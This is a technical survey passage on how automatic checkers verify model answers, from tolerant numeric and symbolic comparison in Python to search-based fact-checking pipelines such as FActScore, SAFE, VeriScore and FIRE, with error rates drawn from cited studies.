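Most code checks end by comparing two values, and a careless comparison rejects right answers. √2 solves x² − 2 = 0, but Python rounds √2, so a program that substitutes it into the left side gets about 0.0000000000000004 instead of zero. The example shows the mistake and its correction, first for numbers and then for formulas.

```python
import math
from sympy import symbols, simplify

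left_side = math.sqrt(2)**2 - 2
print(left_side == 0)                            # False: wrongly rejects
print(math.isclose(left_side, 0))                # False: still rejects
print(math.isclose(left_side, 0, abs_tol=1e-9))  # True: corrected

x = symbols("x")
a = (x + 1)**2
b = x**2 + 2*x + 1
print(a == b)                                    # False: wrongly rejects
print(simplify(a - b) == 0)                      # True: corrected
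```

T1's prompt prescribes the function `math.isclose` for comparing numbers. By default, the function treats two numbers as close if they differ by at most one billionth of the larger absolute value. A nonzero number never passes this test against zero, so a program that compares numbers with zero has to set an absolute tolerance with `abs_tol`.

In `sympy`, `==` compares only the form of two formulas, so the corrected program subtracts one from the other and simplifies the result. A leftover expression does not prove the answer wrong, because `simplify` sometimes fails to reduce a difference that is zero. The program can then evaluate both formulas at several random points. They are not equivalent if they clearly differ at any point, and very probably equivalent if they agree at every tested point, provided the points are not special ones such as 0 and 1, where x and x² agree.

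Fractions stay exact only if the program enters them as fractions. In Python, `Fraction(1, 10)` is exactly one tenth, but `Fraction(0.1)` keeps the rounding error in the floating-point number 0.1. Rounded answers need a tolerance that matches the precision the question asks for. If the exact value is 32/11, or 2.909…, and the question asks for two decimal places, 2.91 is right and the program should allow a difference of 0.005.

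Differences in units can also make a program reject a correct answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle, and of 3 hours and 180 minutes. Comparing only the numbers would reject both pairs, so the program has to convert the values to a common unit before comparing them.

A checker with too loose a tolerance accepts wrong answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a checker that allowed a difference of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer from 10,000 upward, including 10,001 for 10,000. Whole-number answers such as counts therefore need an exact comparison.

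With enough care, both false confirmations and false rejections can become rare. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit in which a calibrated checker for scientific computing tasks passed 3 of 800 invalid outputs and failed 6 of 400 valid ones. Two of the three false confirmations were circuit values that differed from the reference by one unit but fell within the tolerance. All six false rejections were surfaces with the right shape but divided into a different mesh.

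### Crashes and timeouts are not rejections

A checking program may also crash or run too long, which says nothing about the answer. The code that runs the check should keep this outcome apart from "fail":

```python
import subprocess, sys

try:
    run = subprocess.run([sys.executable, "check.py"],
                         capture_output=True, text=True, timeout=5)
    output = run.stdout.strip() if run.returncode == 0 else ""
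except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
    output = ""

verdict = {"True": "pass", "False": "fail"}.get(output, "undecided")
```

Anything other than a clean "True" or "False" becomes "undecided". (A program that a model has written should also run in a sandbox, an environment without access to the user's files.)

Xin shows why it matters to count crashes separately from rejections when measuring a checker. One of the four programs in that study returned no verdict on 12.7% of right answers but accepted all the other right answers. It compared answers correctly but could not always read the input. Counting crashes as rejections would hide this. It would also make a broken checker look better than it is on wrong answers, because a program that crashed on all of them would seem to reject them perfectly.

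### How often answer-matching programs err

Programs that mark answers against a key make the same kind of comparison, so studies of them show how often the comparison goes wrong. Rule-based programs standardize the notation and apply hand-written rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested three of them on answers to problems from four maths datasets, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right. But they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of right answers. False rejections became more common as the models answering the problems got stronger, because strong models solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

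Many of these rejections have trivial causes. In the audit of four checkers that Gupta and Joshi cite, Xin rewrote known right answers without changing their value. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in Math-Verify, a widely used library, at its default setting. It accepted one half written as a fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Switching to a second setting reversed the verdict on half of all the pairs. Models don't produce such rewrites in the proportions that Xin used, so these numbers show which kinds of rewrites make checkers fail, but not how often checkers fail in practice. Still, stripping spaces and final punctuation before comparing answers is an easy fix.

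Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models judge again 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The two models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in either the rejected answer or the reference answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation.

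The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with the 14% above. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and a checker rejects 10 of those along with all 30 wrong ones. It has rejected 14% of the right answers, but 25% of its rejections are mistakes. The share of rejections that are mistakes grows as the generator improves, even if the checker stays the same.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify can err on problems with several answers, and that reading the reference answer into the program can alter the expression.

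A language model handles varied wording better than a rule-based program but tends to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH500 in which a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In another study, however, a 7-billion-parameter reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

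A sensible compromise is to apply the rules first and consult a model only about the answers they reject. In tests by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, this raised the share of right answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still right. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with both kinds of checker and found that the quality of the checking model matters most when answers are hard to compare.

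Even strong models make many mistakes on the hardest comparisons between an answer and a reference. For *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) assembled 2,500 such pairs from mathematics and the sciences, favouring cases on which language models disagreed. Without tools, GPT-5 judged 84.9% of the pairs correctly, and 74.6% of the physics pairs. Ordinary answers would be easier to judge, since the selection left out most of the obvious cases.

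### CoSineVerifier: deciding when to compute

Two physics formulas can look entirely different but have the same value. A model may misjudge this by reading the formulas, but can settle it with a short calculation. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to decide when such a calculation is worth making. The model receives the question, the answer being checked and a reference answer. It can give a verdict immediately, write a Python program or call a unit converter.

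In one published example, a block slides down a movable wedge and the question asks how long it takes. The generator's answer is 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5 seconds, and the reference answer is √(1604(2 + √3)/505) seconds. The verifier writes a program that evaluates both formulas. The interpreter prints about 4.89 and 3.44, and the verdict is "fail". The program doesn't use physics to work out the sliding time, because the reference answer supplies it.

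In two other published examples, the verifier returns "fail" after a less reliable check. In one, the answer is an energy of −7.00 kJ/mol and the reference answer is in electronvolts. The verifier leaves out the minus sign when it calls the unit converter. This doesn't change the verdict because the sizes also differ, but an answer with the right size and the wrong sign would have passed. In the other, the question gives the folded structure of an RNA molecule and asks for a sequence. The verifier tests whether the answer exactly matches the reference sequence. Many sequences can fold into the same structure, so a mismatch doesn't show that the answer is wrong. A better program would test whether the sequence folds into the given structure.

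Access to tools was not enough by itself. After a first round of training on examples, the model's verdicts were correct in 76.9% of the cases where it used a tool. This figure rose to 90.0% after Feng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, with a bonus for a correct verdict reached with a tool and a penalty for a wrong verdict reached without one.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on two tests. VerifyBench-Hard has 1,000 cases, and SCI-VerifyBench, which Zheng and colleagues built, has 2,500.

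| Verifier | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier with tools | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| OpenAI's o3, no tools | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| The untrained starting model, no tools | 84.1 | 82.4 |

A small model with tools thus did better than a much larger one without them. It is unclear how much the tools contributed, because Feng and colleagues did not test the same trained model with the tools switched off. The 2.2-point difference between CoSineVerifier and o3 is also small enough to treat with caution. The open model gpt-oss-20b scores 85.0% on SCI-VerifyBench in their paper but 70.3% in the paper by Zheng and colleagues, so the prompts or settings must differ a good deal, and they evidently change scores by much more than 2.2 points.

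In ordinary use, there is no reference answer. A verifier could solve the problem itself and give CoSineVerifier the result as the reference, and CoSineVerifier would then handle differences in units and equivalent forms. But CoSineVerifier's prompt tells the model that the reference is always correct, so if the verifier's solution were wrong, CoSineVerifier would reject a correct answer.

### AutoPyVerifier: searching for reusable checks

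CoSineVerifier writes a new program each time it computes something. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) instead searches for a small set of Python functions that can check every answer to one type of task. The search requires a collection of answers labeled right or wrong. A language model first writes several sets of functions. In each round, the search picks a promising set, and the model examines up to ten wrong answers that the set accepted and up to ten right answers that it rejected. The model diagnoses the faults and proposes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the search returns the best set found, with a preference for smaller ones. The final sets had one to six functions.

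The measure of success is F1, a score up to 100 that is high only when a check passes most right answers and few wrong ones. With GPT-5.4 writing the functions, F1 rose from 38.8 to 80.1 on 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers and got 22 of the 60 right. If F1 here is an average over right and wrong answers, a check that rejected all 60 would also score 38.8, so the search appears to have started from useless functions.

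The 80.1 is optimistic because it is the best result from 27 settings and comes from the same answers that guided the search. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also applied the finished functions to new answers that another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave to the same problems, and F1 was 74.8.

The printed functions for AIME also show that the check is less mechanical than it seems. The main function compares the generator's answer with a field named `reference_answer`. According to the printed prompts, a language model fills in that field using only the question and the generator's answer, without an answer key. Unless the model leaves the field empty, it has to take the reference from the answer being checked or solve the problem itself. In the second case, the check amounts to solving the problem again and comparing the two answers in Python.

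The set for LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, includes a function that searches the code for words such as "probably" and "maybe". Hesitant comments may well be more common in wrong programs, but deleting them would not correct the errors.

In the last experiment, GPT-4.1 could call the functions on a draft before giving its final answer. Its AIME score rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, a difference of four problems. Some of that gain may come from answers that GPT-5.4, a stronger model, had supplied through the reference field. The clearest gain was on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions about its output. GPT-4.1's score on 300 prompts rose from 34.7% to 51.7%. Code can often check such instructions directly, for instance by counting words, and the model can use the result to revise its draft.

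### What code cannot check

None of these programs tests whether the verifier has understood the question. Running a calculation also can't establish most steps of a proof, because a proof usually covers infinitely many cases and a program can check only some of them. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. A program that tried those forty values would support the claim that the formula always gives a prime, but the claim fails at n = 40, where the result is 41 × 41. A program can still refute a general claim by finding a counterexample.

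A language model can check a written proof instead, but it can also make mistakes. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes verifiers that reject valid proofs for omitting routine steps or following a different convention. One verifier rejected a proof for building a standard family of sets from closed intervals rather than open ones, although both give the same family.

Formal proof checkers remove this dependence on a reader's judgment. In Lean, the best known, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the rules. A proof that passes holds for every case the theorem covers. But someone still has to translate the original problem into a formal statement, and Gupta and Joshi point out that the kernel doesn't check this translation. They cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833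 findings, including statements that are vacuously true and others that nobody could prove. They also cite a system that translates a model's answers into formal statements and then proves them, but only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right.

Programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its written specification, can also pass verification when the specification misses the intended rules. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) looks for such specifications by altering the conditions in them and checking whether the results change. For example, if changing a minimum age from 18 to 21 affects no result, the specification doesn't really contain the age rule, even though the program has passed verification.

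## Checking factual claims with a search tool

To check a factual claim, such as where a painter died, the verifier has to find a text that records the fact. A factual answer may also mix true and false statements over several paragraphs. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 separate pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single verdict on such a sentence would not show which part is unsupported.

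Most systems split the answer into atomic claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, and drop any that can't be checked against a source. For each remaining claim, they write a search query, retrieve passages and judge the claim against them. They then combine the verdicts.

### One short biography, step by step

Suppose someone asks who the painter Francis Bacon was, and the generator answers:

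> Francis Bacon was born in Dublin in 1909 and became the greatest painter of his century. He taught himself to paint and died in London.

Splitting the answer gives five claims: Bacon was born in Dublin, he was born in 1909, he was the greatest painter of his century, he taught himself to paint, and he died in London. The last claim is false because he died in Madrid.

"He died in London" doesn't identify anyone, so the verifier has to restore the name. The name alone is not enough here, because the claim is about the painter Francis Bacon, and the philosopher Francis Bacon did die in London, in 1626. A search for "Francis Bacon died in London" may well return a page about the philosopher. A verifier that sees only the claim and that page will falsely confirm the claim, even though the passage is accurate and the model has read it correctly. The rewritten claim should be "Francis Bacon,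 the painter, died in London". Taking the identifying detail from the question is safer than taking it from the answer, since a wrong birth year copied from the answer into every claim could make every claim fail.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose a test for whether a claim has lost context that matters. The tester writes a second version with as much context as possible, searches for evidence on both versions and compares the verdicts. For example, "Francis Bacon died in London" passes but fails once "the painter" is added, so the missing context mattered. If the verdicts agree, the short version is usually good enough, even if it looks vague. One exception is a claim that passes for the wrong reason. If a sentence calls a man named Miller the architect of an immigration policy, the shortened claim "Miller has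 been described as an architect" could pass on evidence about someone who designs buildings.

The claim that Bacon was the greatest painter of his century is an opinion, so the verifier drops it. If the answer had attributed the opinion to critics, the verifier could check whether critics had expressed it. *TriQua* (2026) treats reported opinions this way in its splitting prompt, which also instructs the model to keep any fact contained in an opinion. From "the innovative Company X released Product Y", the model would keep the release and leave out "innovative".

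Four claims remain:

| Claim about the painter | Query | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| born in Dublin | Francis Bacon painter birthplace | born in Dublin | pass |
| born in 1909 | Francis Bacon painter date of birth | born on 28 October 1909 | pass |
| taught himself to paint | Francis Bacon painter training | no formal art training | pass |
| died in London | Francis Bacon painter place of death | died in Madrid in 1992 | fail |

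Three of the four claims pass, so the answer scores 75%. Under a stricter rule, one failed claim fails the whole answer.

### FActScore, FacTool and SAFE

Min and colleagues designed FActScore to measure how accurate a model's biographies are. For an answer $y$ with a list of atomic claims $A_y$ and a chosen knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } A_y}$$

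A model's FActScore is the average share of its claims that a source supports, taken over all the questions it answers. By design, it measures support rather than truth. In the main experiments, freelancers checked model-written biographies of 183 people against the English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people appeared less often in the text that models learn from.

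Min and colleagues then automated the procedure. One model split the biography into claims, a retriever fetched Wikipedia passages, and a second model judged each claim true or false. They report that the automatic score came within two percentage points of the human one when they used the best variant for each generator. That figure measures error in the average score, not accuracy on single claims. A coin flip would pass half of all claims, which would put it within 7.5 points of the human score for InstructGPT and 8.3 points for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT verified the claims with retrieval, it was off by 5.1 and 6.8 points, although it judged single claims better than the smaller model that came closer on average. Most of ChatGPT's errors were false confirmations, which all raise the score, whereas the smaller model's errors largely cancelled out. A low average error therefore doesn't show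 that a verifier can reliably decide which sentence of an answer to delete.

*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) used the open web instead. It extracts claims of at most 15 words, writes two Google queries for each, and has a model judge the claim from the search snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. The researchers tested it on 233 claims from ChatGPT's answers, 177 true and 56 false. The table compares it with the same model reviewing the claims without a tool, using the better of two prompts. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

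| Verifier | Method | False claims passed | True claims failed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | review without a tool | 22 of 56 | 25 of 177 | 79.8% |
| GPT-4 | FacTool | 11 of 56 | 26 of 177 | 84.1% |
| ChatGPT | review without a tool | 40 of 56 | 17 of 177 | 75.5% |
| ChatGPT | FacTool | 13 of 56 | 47 of 177 | 74.2% |

For GPT-4, search halved the false confirmations and added almost no false rejections. For ChatGPT, it removed 27 false confirmations but added 30 false rejections, so the last column shows little net change. Chern and colleagues found that ChatGPT often had the right evidence but misread it. For example, it rejected the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States on the grounds that a man in San Francisco had created it, which supports the claim.

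FacTool also checks citations by looking up each title in Google Scholar and comparing the authors and year. GPT-4 gave the right verdict on 98.4% of 186 citations with this tool and on less than half without it. Citations are among the easiest claims to check because a catalogue entry either matches or doesn't, so the model has little to interpret.

Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024. It splits an answer into claims, rewrites vague references, and removes claims that are irrelevant to the question. It then sends Google a series of queries about each remaining claim before judging it. Its developers compared it with human annotators on about 16,000 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE's verdicts matched the annotators' on 72% of them. In a sample of 100 disagreements,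 SAFE was judged right in 76. VentureBeat doesn't report who judged those 100 cases, so the reliability of the 76% figure is unclear.

If the sample is typical, SAFE was right on at most 72 + 0.76 × 28 = 93% of the facts and the annotators on at most 79%. We can give only upper limits because both figures assume that SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed. SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as the annotators.

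SAFE's developers called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher known for criticising inflated claims, objected that it might only mean better than "an underpaid crowd worker". Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) note in *VeriScore* that the developers had evaluated SAFE only on FActScore's biographies. The annotators were therefore the freelancers whom Min and colleagues had hired at $15 to $25 an hour, or about $4 per biography. Where two of them labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, so their work was not careless. However, they had to judge each fact by the English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. SAFE may therefore have won some disagreements because Wikipedia left out the fact, rather than because its judgment was better.

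### How finely to split

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural end point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one claim per state but could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Song and colleagues found a similar case in which SAFE split a single statement about a house on Saint Helena into four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best in the world. If the first two pass and the others fail, one doubtful statement adds two successes and two failures to the score.

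Song and colleagues built VeriScore in response. It extracts only claims about an event or state that an outside source could confirm, and keeps the details of time and place that identify it. The model reads up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after it, so it can replace pronouns while extracting claims instead of in a separate step. Three annotators compared its claims with SAFE's on texts ranging from biographies to personal anecdotes, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. They judged the lists by how little uncheckable material each contained, which is what VeriScore aims to minimize, so the result is only weak evidence that its final verdicts are better.

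Some statements lose meaning when split into separate claims. Song and colleagues quote the statement that a championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A verifier can confirm the win and the reputation separately, but neither shows that the win strengthened the reputation. Many explanations in history and science also link one fact to another, and a verifier that splits them can confirm each fact without testing the link.

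Splitting can also introduce errors. Metropolitansky and Larson ask whether each claim follows from the original text and whether the claims together cover everything checkable in it. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends deleting any claim that the original sentence doesn't support, since otherwise claims the splitter made up count against the generator. With one splitting method, this removed only 1.2 of 43.5 claims on average. The same paper found that a text's FActScore changes with the splitting method, so scores from different splitters aren't comparable.

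A sentence may also have two readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's system, tries to resolve the ambiguity from the surrounding text. If readers would probably still disagree, it sets the whole sentence aside, including any clear parts. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a similar option, "Cannot be decontextualized". Setting a sentence aside avoids checking a claim that the generator never made, but users should see which sentences went unchecked, because they may otherwise assume those sentences passed.

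Evidence that splitting claims makes verdicts more accurate is mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four parts each and checked each part against a document already provided. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, and the cost rose two to four times. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into sub-questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some sub-questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the figure that mattered. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests an explanation. Splitting helped when each part had its own matching evidence and the verdicts on the parts were reliable. It made no difference or did harm when the evidence was gathered for the claim as a whole or the verdicts on the parts were unreliable.

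This suggests splitting a sentence when its parts need different searches, as Bacon's training and place of death might, and leaving it whole when one passage would be enough to check all of it.

### Where to search, and how often

A fixed collection, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, gives the same evidence every time, and its quality is known. The open web covers more, but it changes from day to day and contains pages that are wrong or were planted to mislead. Two studies seem to disagree about how much the choice matters. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE's procedure and reports very little effect. Across answers, its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's own at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. But *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article after VeriScore had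 checked them on the web. For methods that write long answers, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points, and the ranking of the methods changed.

The results are compatible because a high correlation doesn't rule out that one source supports far fewer claims overall. It means that answers with many supported claims under one source also have many under the other, and long answers will have more under both. The second study also used a single article per person, whereas *FactAlign* could search all of Wikipedia. This restriction matters, since Min and colleagues found that annotators had wrongly marked a writer's job at a newspaper as unsupported because only the newspaper's article mentioned it. The drop alone doesn't show whether the missing twenty points were false confirmations from the web or true facts that the article left out.

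Systems also differ in how many queries they send. VeriScore uses the claim itself as its only query and reads up to ten results. Reading past the first few is worthwhile, because annotators who checked such results found that the first supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, the sixth to ninth 27% to 29% of the time, and the last 13.3%.

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the model try different search terms when it finds nothing useful. At each turn, the model either gives a verdict or writes another query, which it can base on earlier results. It stops when it is confident or reaches a limit.

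*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a checker of this kind, with up to two rounds of retrieval, on two small sets of claims. The last column gives the accuracy when the researchers supplied the correct evidence.

| Test | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval | Correct evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, 63 claims | 38.1% | 47.6% | 87.3% |
| ClimateCheck, 55 claims | 60.0% | 56.4% | 70.9% |

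After the second round, the model got six more claims right on AVeriTeC and two fewer on ClimateCheck. Both changes are too small to mean much. The gap to the last column is far larger, at 25 claims on AVeriTeC even after the second round. The model could judge most of those claims correctly when given the right passages. On ClimateCheck, it was wrong on 29% of the claims even with the correct evidence, so its judging also needs to improve there.

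### When the search finds nothing

A search often returns passages that neither support nor contradict a claim. When annotators checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 that the search results couldn't settle. The verifier can fail unsettled claims, pass them, or leave them undecided and exclude them from the calculation.

Take an answer with ten claims, of which the evidence supports six, contradicts one and doesn't settle three.

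| Rule for the three unsettled claims | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fail them | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 6 / 7 | 86% |
| Pass them | 9 / 10 | 90% |

Every row has the same answer and evidence. For the 320 claims above, the three rules give scores of 55%, 95% and 97%, so readers need to know which rule was used to interpret the score.

FActScore and VeriScore fail a claim when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, while T1's Wikipedia check passes it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, gives such claims their own label, "insufficient material", separate from "contradicted". Its prompt also includes the rule "Failed acquisition is not contradiction", so a page that doesn't load can't count against a claim.

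The right rule depends on whether the source would mention the fact if it were true. Min and colleagues give the example of an answer that lists the 1934 film *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's notable films. Her Wikipedia article doesn't mention the film, and the film's article doesn't mention her. Since articles about films usually list their cast, this is good evidence of an error. Song and colleagues found no source for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, but few web pages would mention that even if it were true. Reporting three counts (here six supported, one contradicted and three unsettled) instead of a percentage avoids applying one rule to both cases.

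In FacTool's tests, a whole answer counts as false if any of its claims is false. Under this rule, a correct answer is more likely to be rejected the more claims it contains. Suppose a verifier wrongly fails 5% of true claims, independently of one another. An answer with ten claims, all true, then passes with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and one with 23 true claims passes only 31% of the time.

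A percentage has the opposite weakness, because an answer can score 100% by making one safe claim. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine the share of claims that are supported, $P$, with a measure of how much the answer contains. If $S$ claims are supported and a good answer should have at least $K$ of them, then

$$R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

With $K = 20$, an answer that makes 20 claims and gets 15 right has $P = R = 0.75$ and scores 0.75. An answer that makes only one claim, a true one, has $P = 1$ but $R = 0.05$, and scores about 0.10. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims that the tested models make for that kind of question, so a short, sufficient answer loses points if the tested models typically make more claims.

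The formula also rewards padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that VeriScore gives credit for supported claims that repeat an earlier one or are irrelevant to the question. For methods that produce long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a second test, Alpaca-Fact.

### Searching less often

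Checking every claim separately is slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore took about 100 seconds per answer on answers that averaged 14 sentences and 23 claims. Each answer required, on average, 14 calls to the model that extracts claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to the model that judges the claims.

FIRE saves searches by letting the model rely on what it already knows. The first turn comes before any search, so a claim that the model is sure about costs a single call. Xie and colleagues checked 559 claims from three test sets:

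| Checker | Model | Cost of model calls | Cost of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4o mini | $0.43 | $2.93 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o mini | $0.14 | $0.20 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 |

With the small model, FIRE cost about a tenth as much as SAFE. Xie and colleagues describe the two as similarly accurate, and on two of the three test sets they were. The third set, FacTool's 233 claims, depends more on uncommon knowledge. On that set, with GPT-4o mini, SAFE accepted about 12 of the 56 false claims as true and FIRE accepted about 23. With GPT-4o the gap was much smaller, about 13 for SAFE and 16 for FIRE. FIRE saves money by trusting the model's confidence, but a small model can be confident even when it lacks the relevant knowledge, which is also the weakness of a review without a tool.

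Requiring GPT-4o mini to search at least once was not a clear improvement either. On a fourth set of claims, the requirement raised the share of false claims the model caught from 74% to 78%, but it lowered the share of true claims the model accepted from 84% to 81% and nearly doubled the cost of searching. A user who mainly wants to avoid having false claims confirmed might accept that trade-off.

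Xie and colleagues also reviewed 135 of FIRE's errors by hand. In 30 cases the outside evidence was missing, incomplete or wrong, and in 16 the model relied on false information from its training. Another 26 were reasoning errors, some caused by excessive strictness, as when the model treated "Word-Cross Puzzle" and "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" as different things. Most of the rest came from flaws in the test sets, such as the name "Elvis Presley" labelled as a claim, or from questions on which sources disagree.

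VeriFastScore saves model calls instead. It sends each sentence of the answer to Google unchanged, puts all the resulting snippets into one long prompt, and has a single model with 8 billion parameters list every claim with a verdict. This takes about a seventh as long as VeriScore. Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on VeriScore's output, and its scores for single answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. For individual claims, the model gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different one on 17.6%, and left out 15%. The correlation was 0.94 for ranking twelve generators by accuracy, where such differences average out. VeriFastScore is therefore reasonable for comparing models but riskier for deciding which sentence in an answer to correct. VeriScore's own verdicts can also be wrong. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that they agreed with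 a consensus of human annotators on 84% of claims.

Sending whole sentences to the search engine reintroduces the problem of lost context. The second sentence about Bacon would be sent as "He taught himself to paint and died in London", which doesn't name him. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that vague sentences can retrieve irrelevant passages.

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) groups claims by subject. Its model marks each claim with high, medium or low confidence. If the model is confident about every claim in a group, it judges them without searching. Otherwise it runs a focused search for the group, writes a short summary of the results and uses that to judge all the claims. For example, a single search for Bacon's biography could settle all four claims about him.

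The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers with human verdicts. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for supported and one for unsupported claims, so a checker can't do well by marking every claim as supported. The number of searches is an average over this benchmark and one other.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
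| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.2% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| EAVer, 8 billion parameters | 3.1 | 74.0 | 35.9% |

A strong 2026 model without search had a higher macro-F1 than all four older search systems. An old pipeline therefore isn't automatically better than asking a current model, and anyone who builds a search check should include the model without search as a baseline. The experiment never gave the 2026 model a search tool, so it doesn't show whether search would help that model. Even the best system in the table accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

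The comparison is only approximate, despite the decimal places, because it counts only claims worded similarly to one on the annotators' list. FIRE's claims matched that list poorly, so its result is based on fewer claims.

### Long research reports

Models with search tools now write research reports with hundreds of cited claims. One way to check these reports is to open each cited source and see whether it supports the claim, as *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) does for each claim and its source. This catches invented support, but it skips uncited claims and passes any claim that faithfully repeats a mistaken source. The prompt in *CompareDR* therefore requires two verdicts, one on whether the cited source supports the claim and one on whether all the evidence does. The presence of a citation tells a reader little about whether a sentence is supported. In PerplexityAI's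 2023 biographies, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from such reports. Their checker, DeepFact-Eval, checks whole sentences instead of splitting them into atomic claims. It reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, and asks detailed questions of each document instead of relying on snippets. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1. The shares of unsupported claims that the checkers passed are estimates calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

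| Checker | Correct verdicts | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | about 23% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 20% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | about 41% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 24% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | about 44% | $0.21 |

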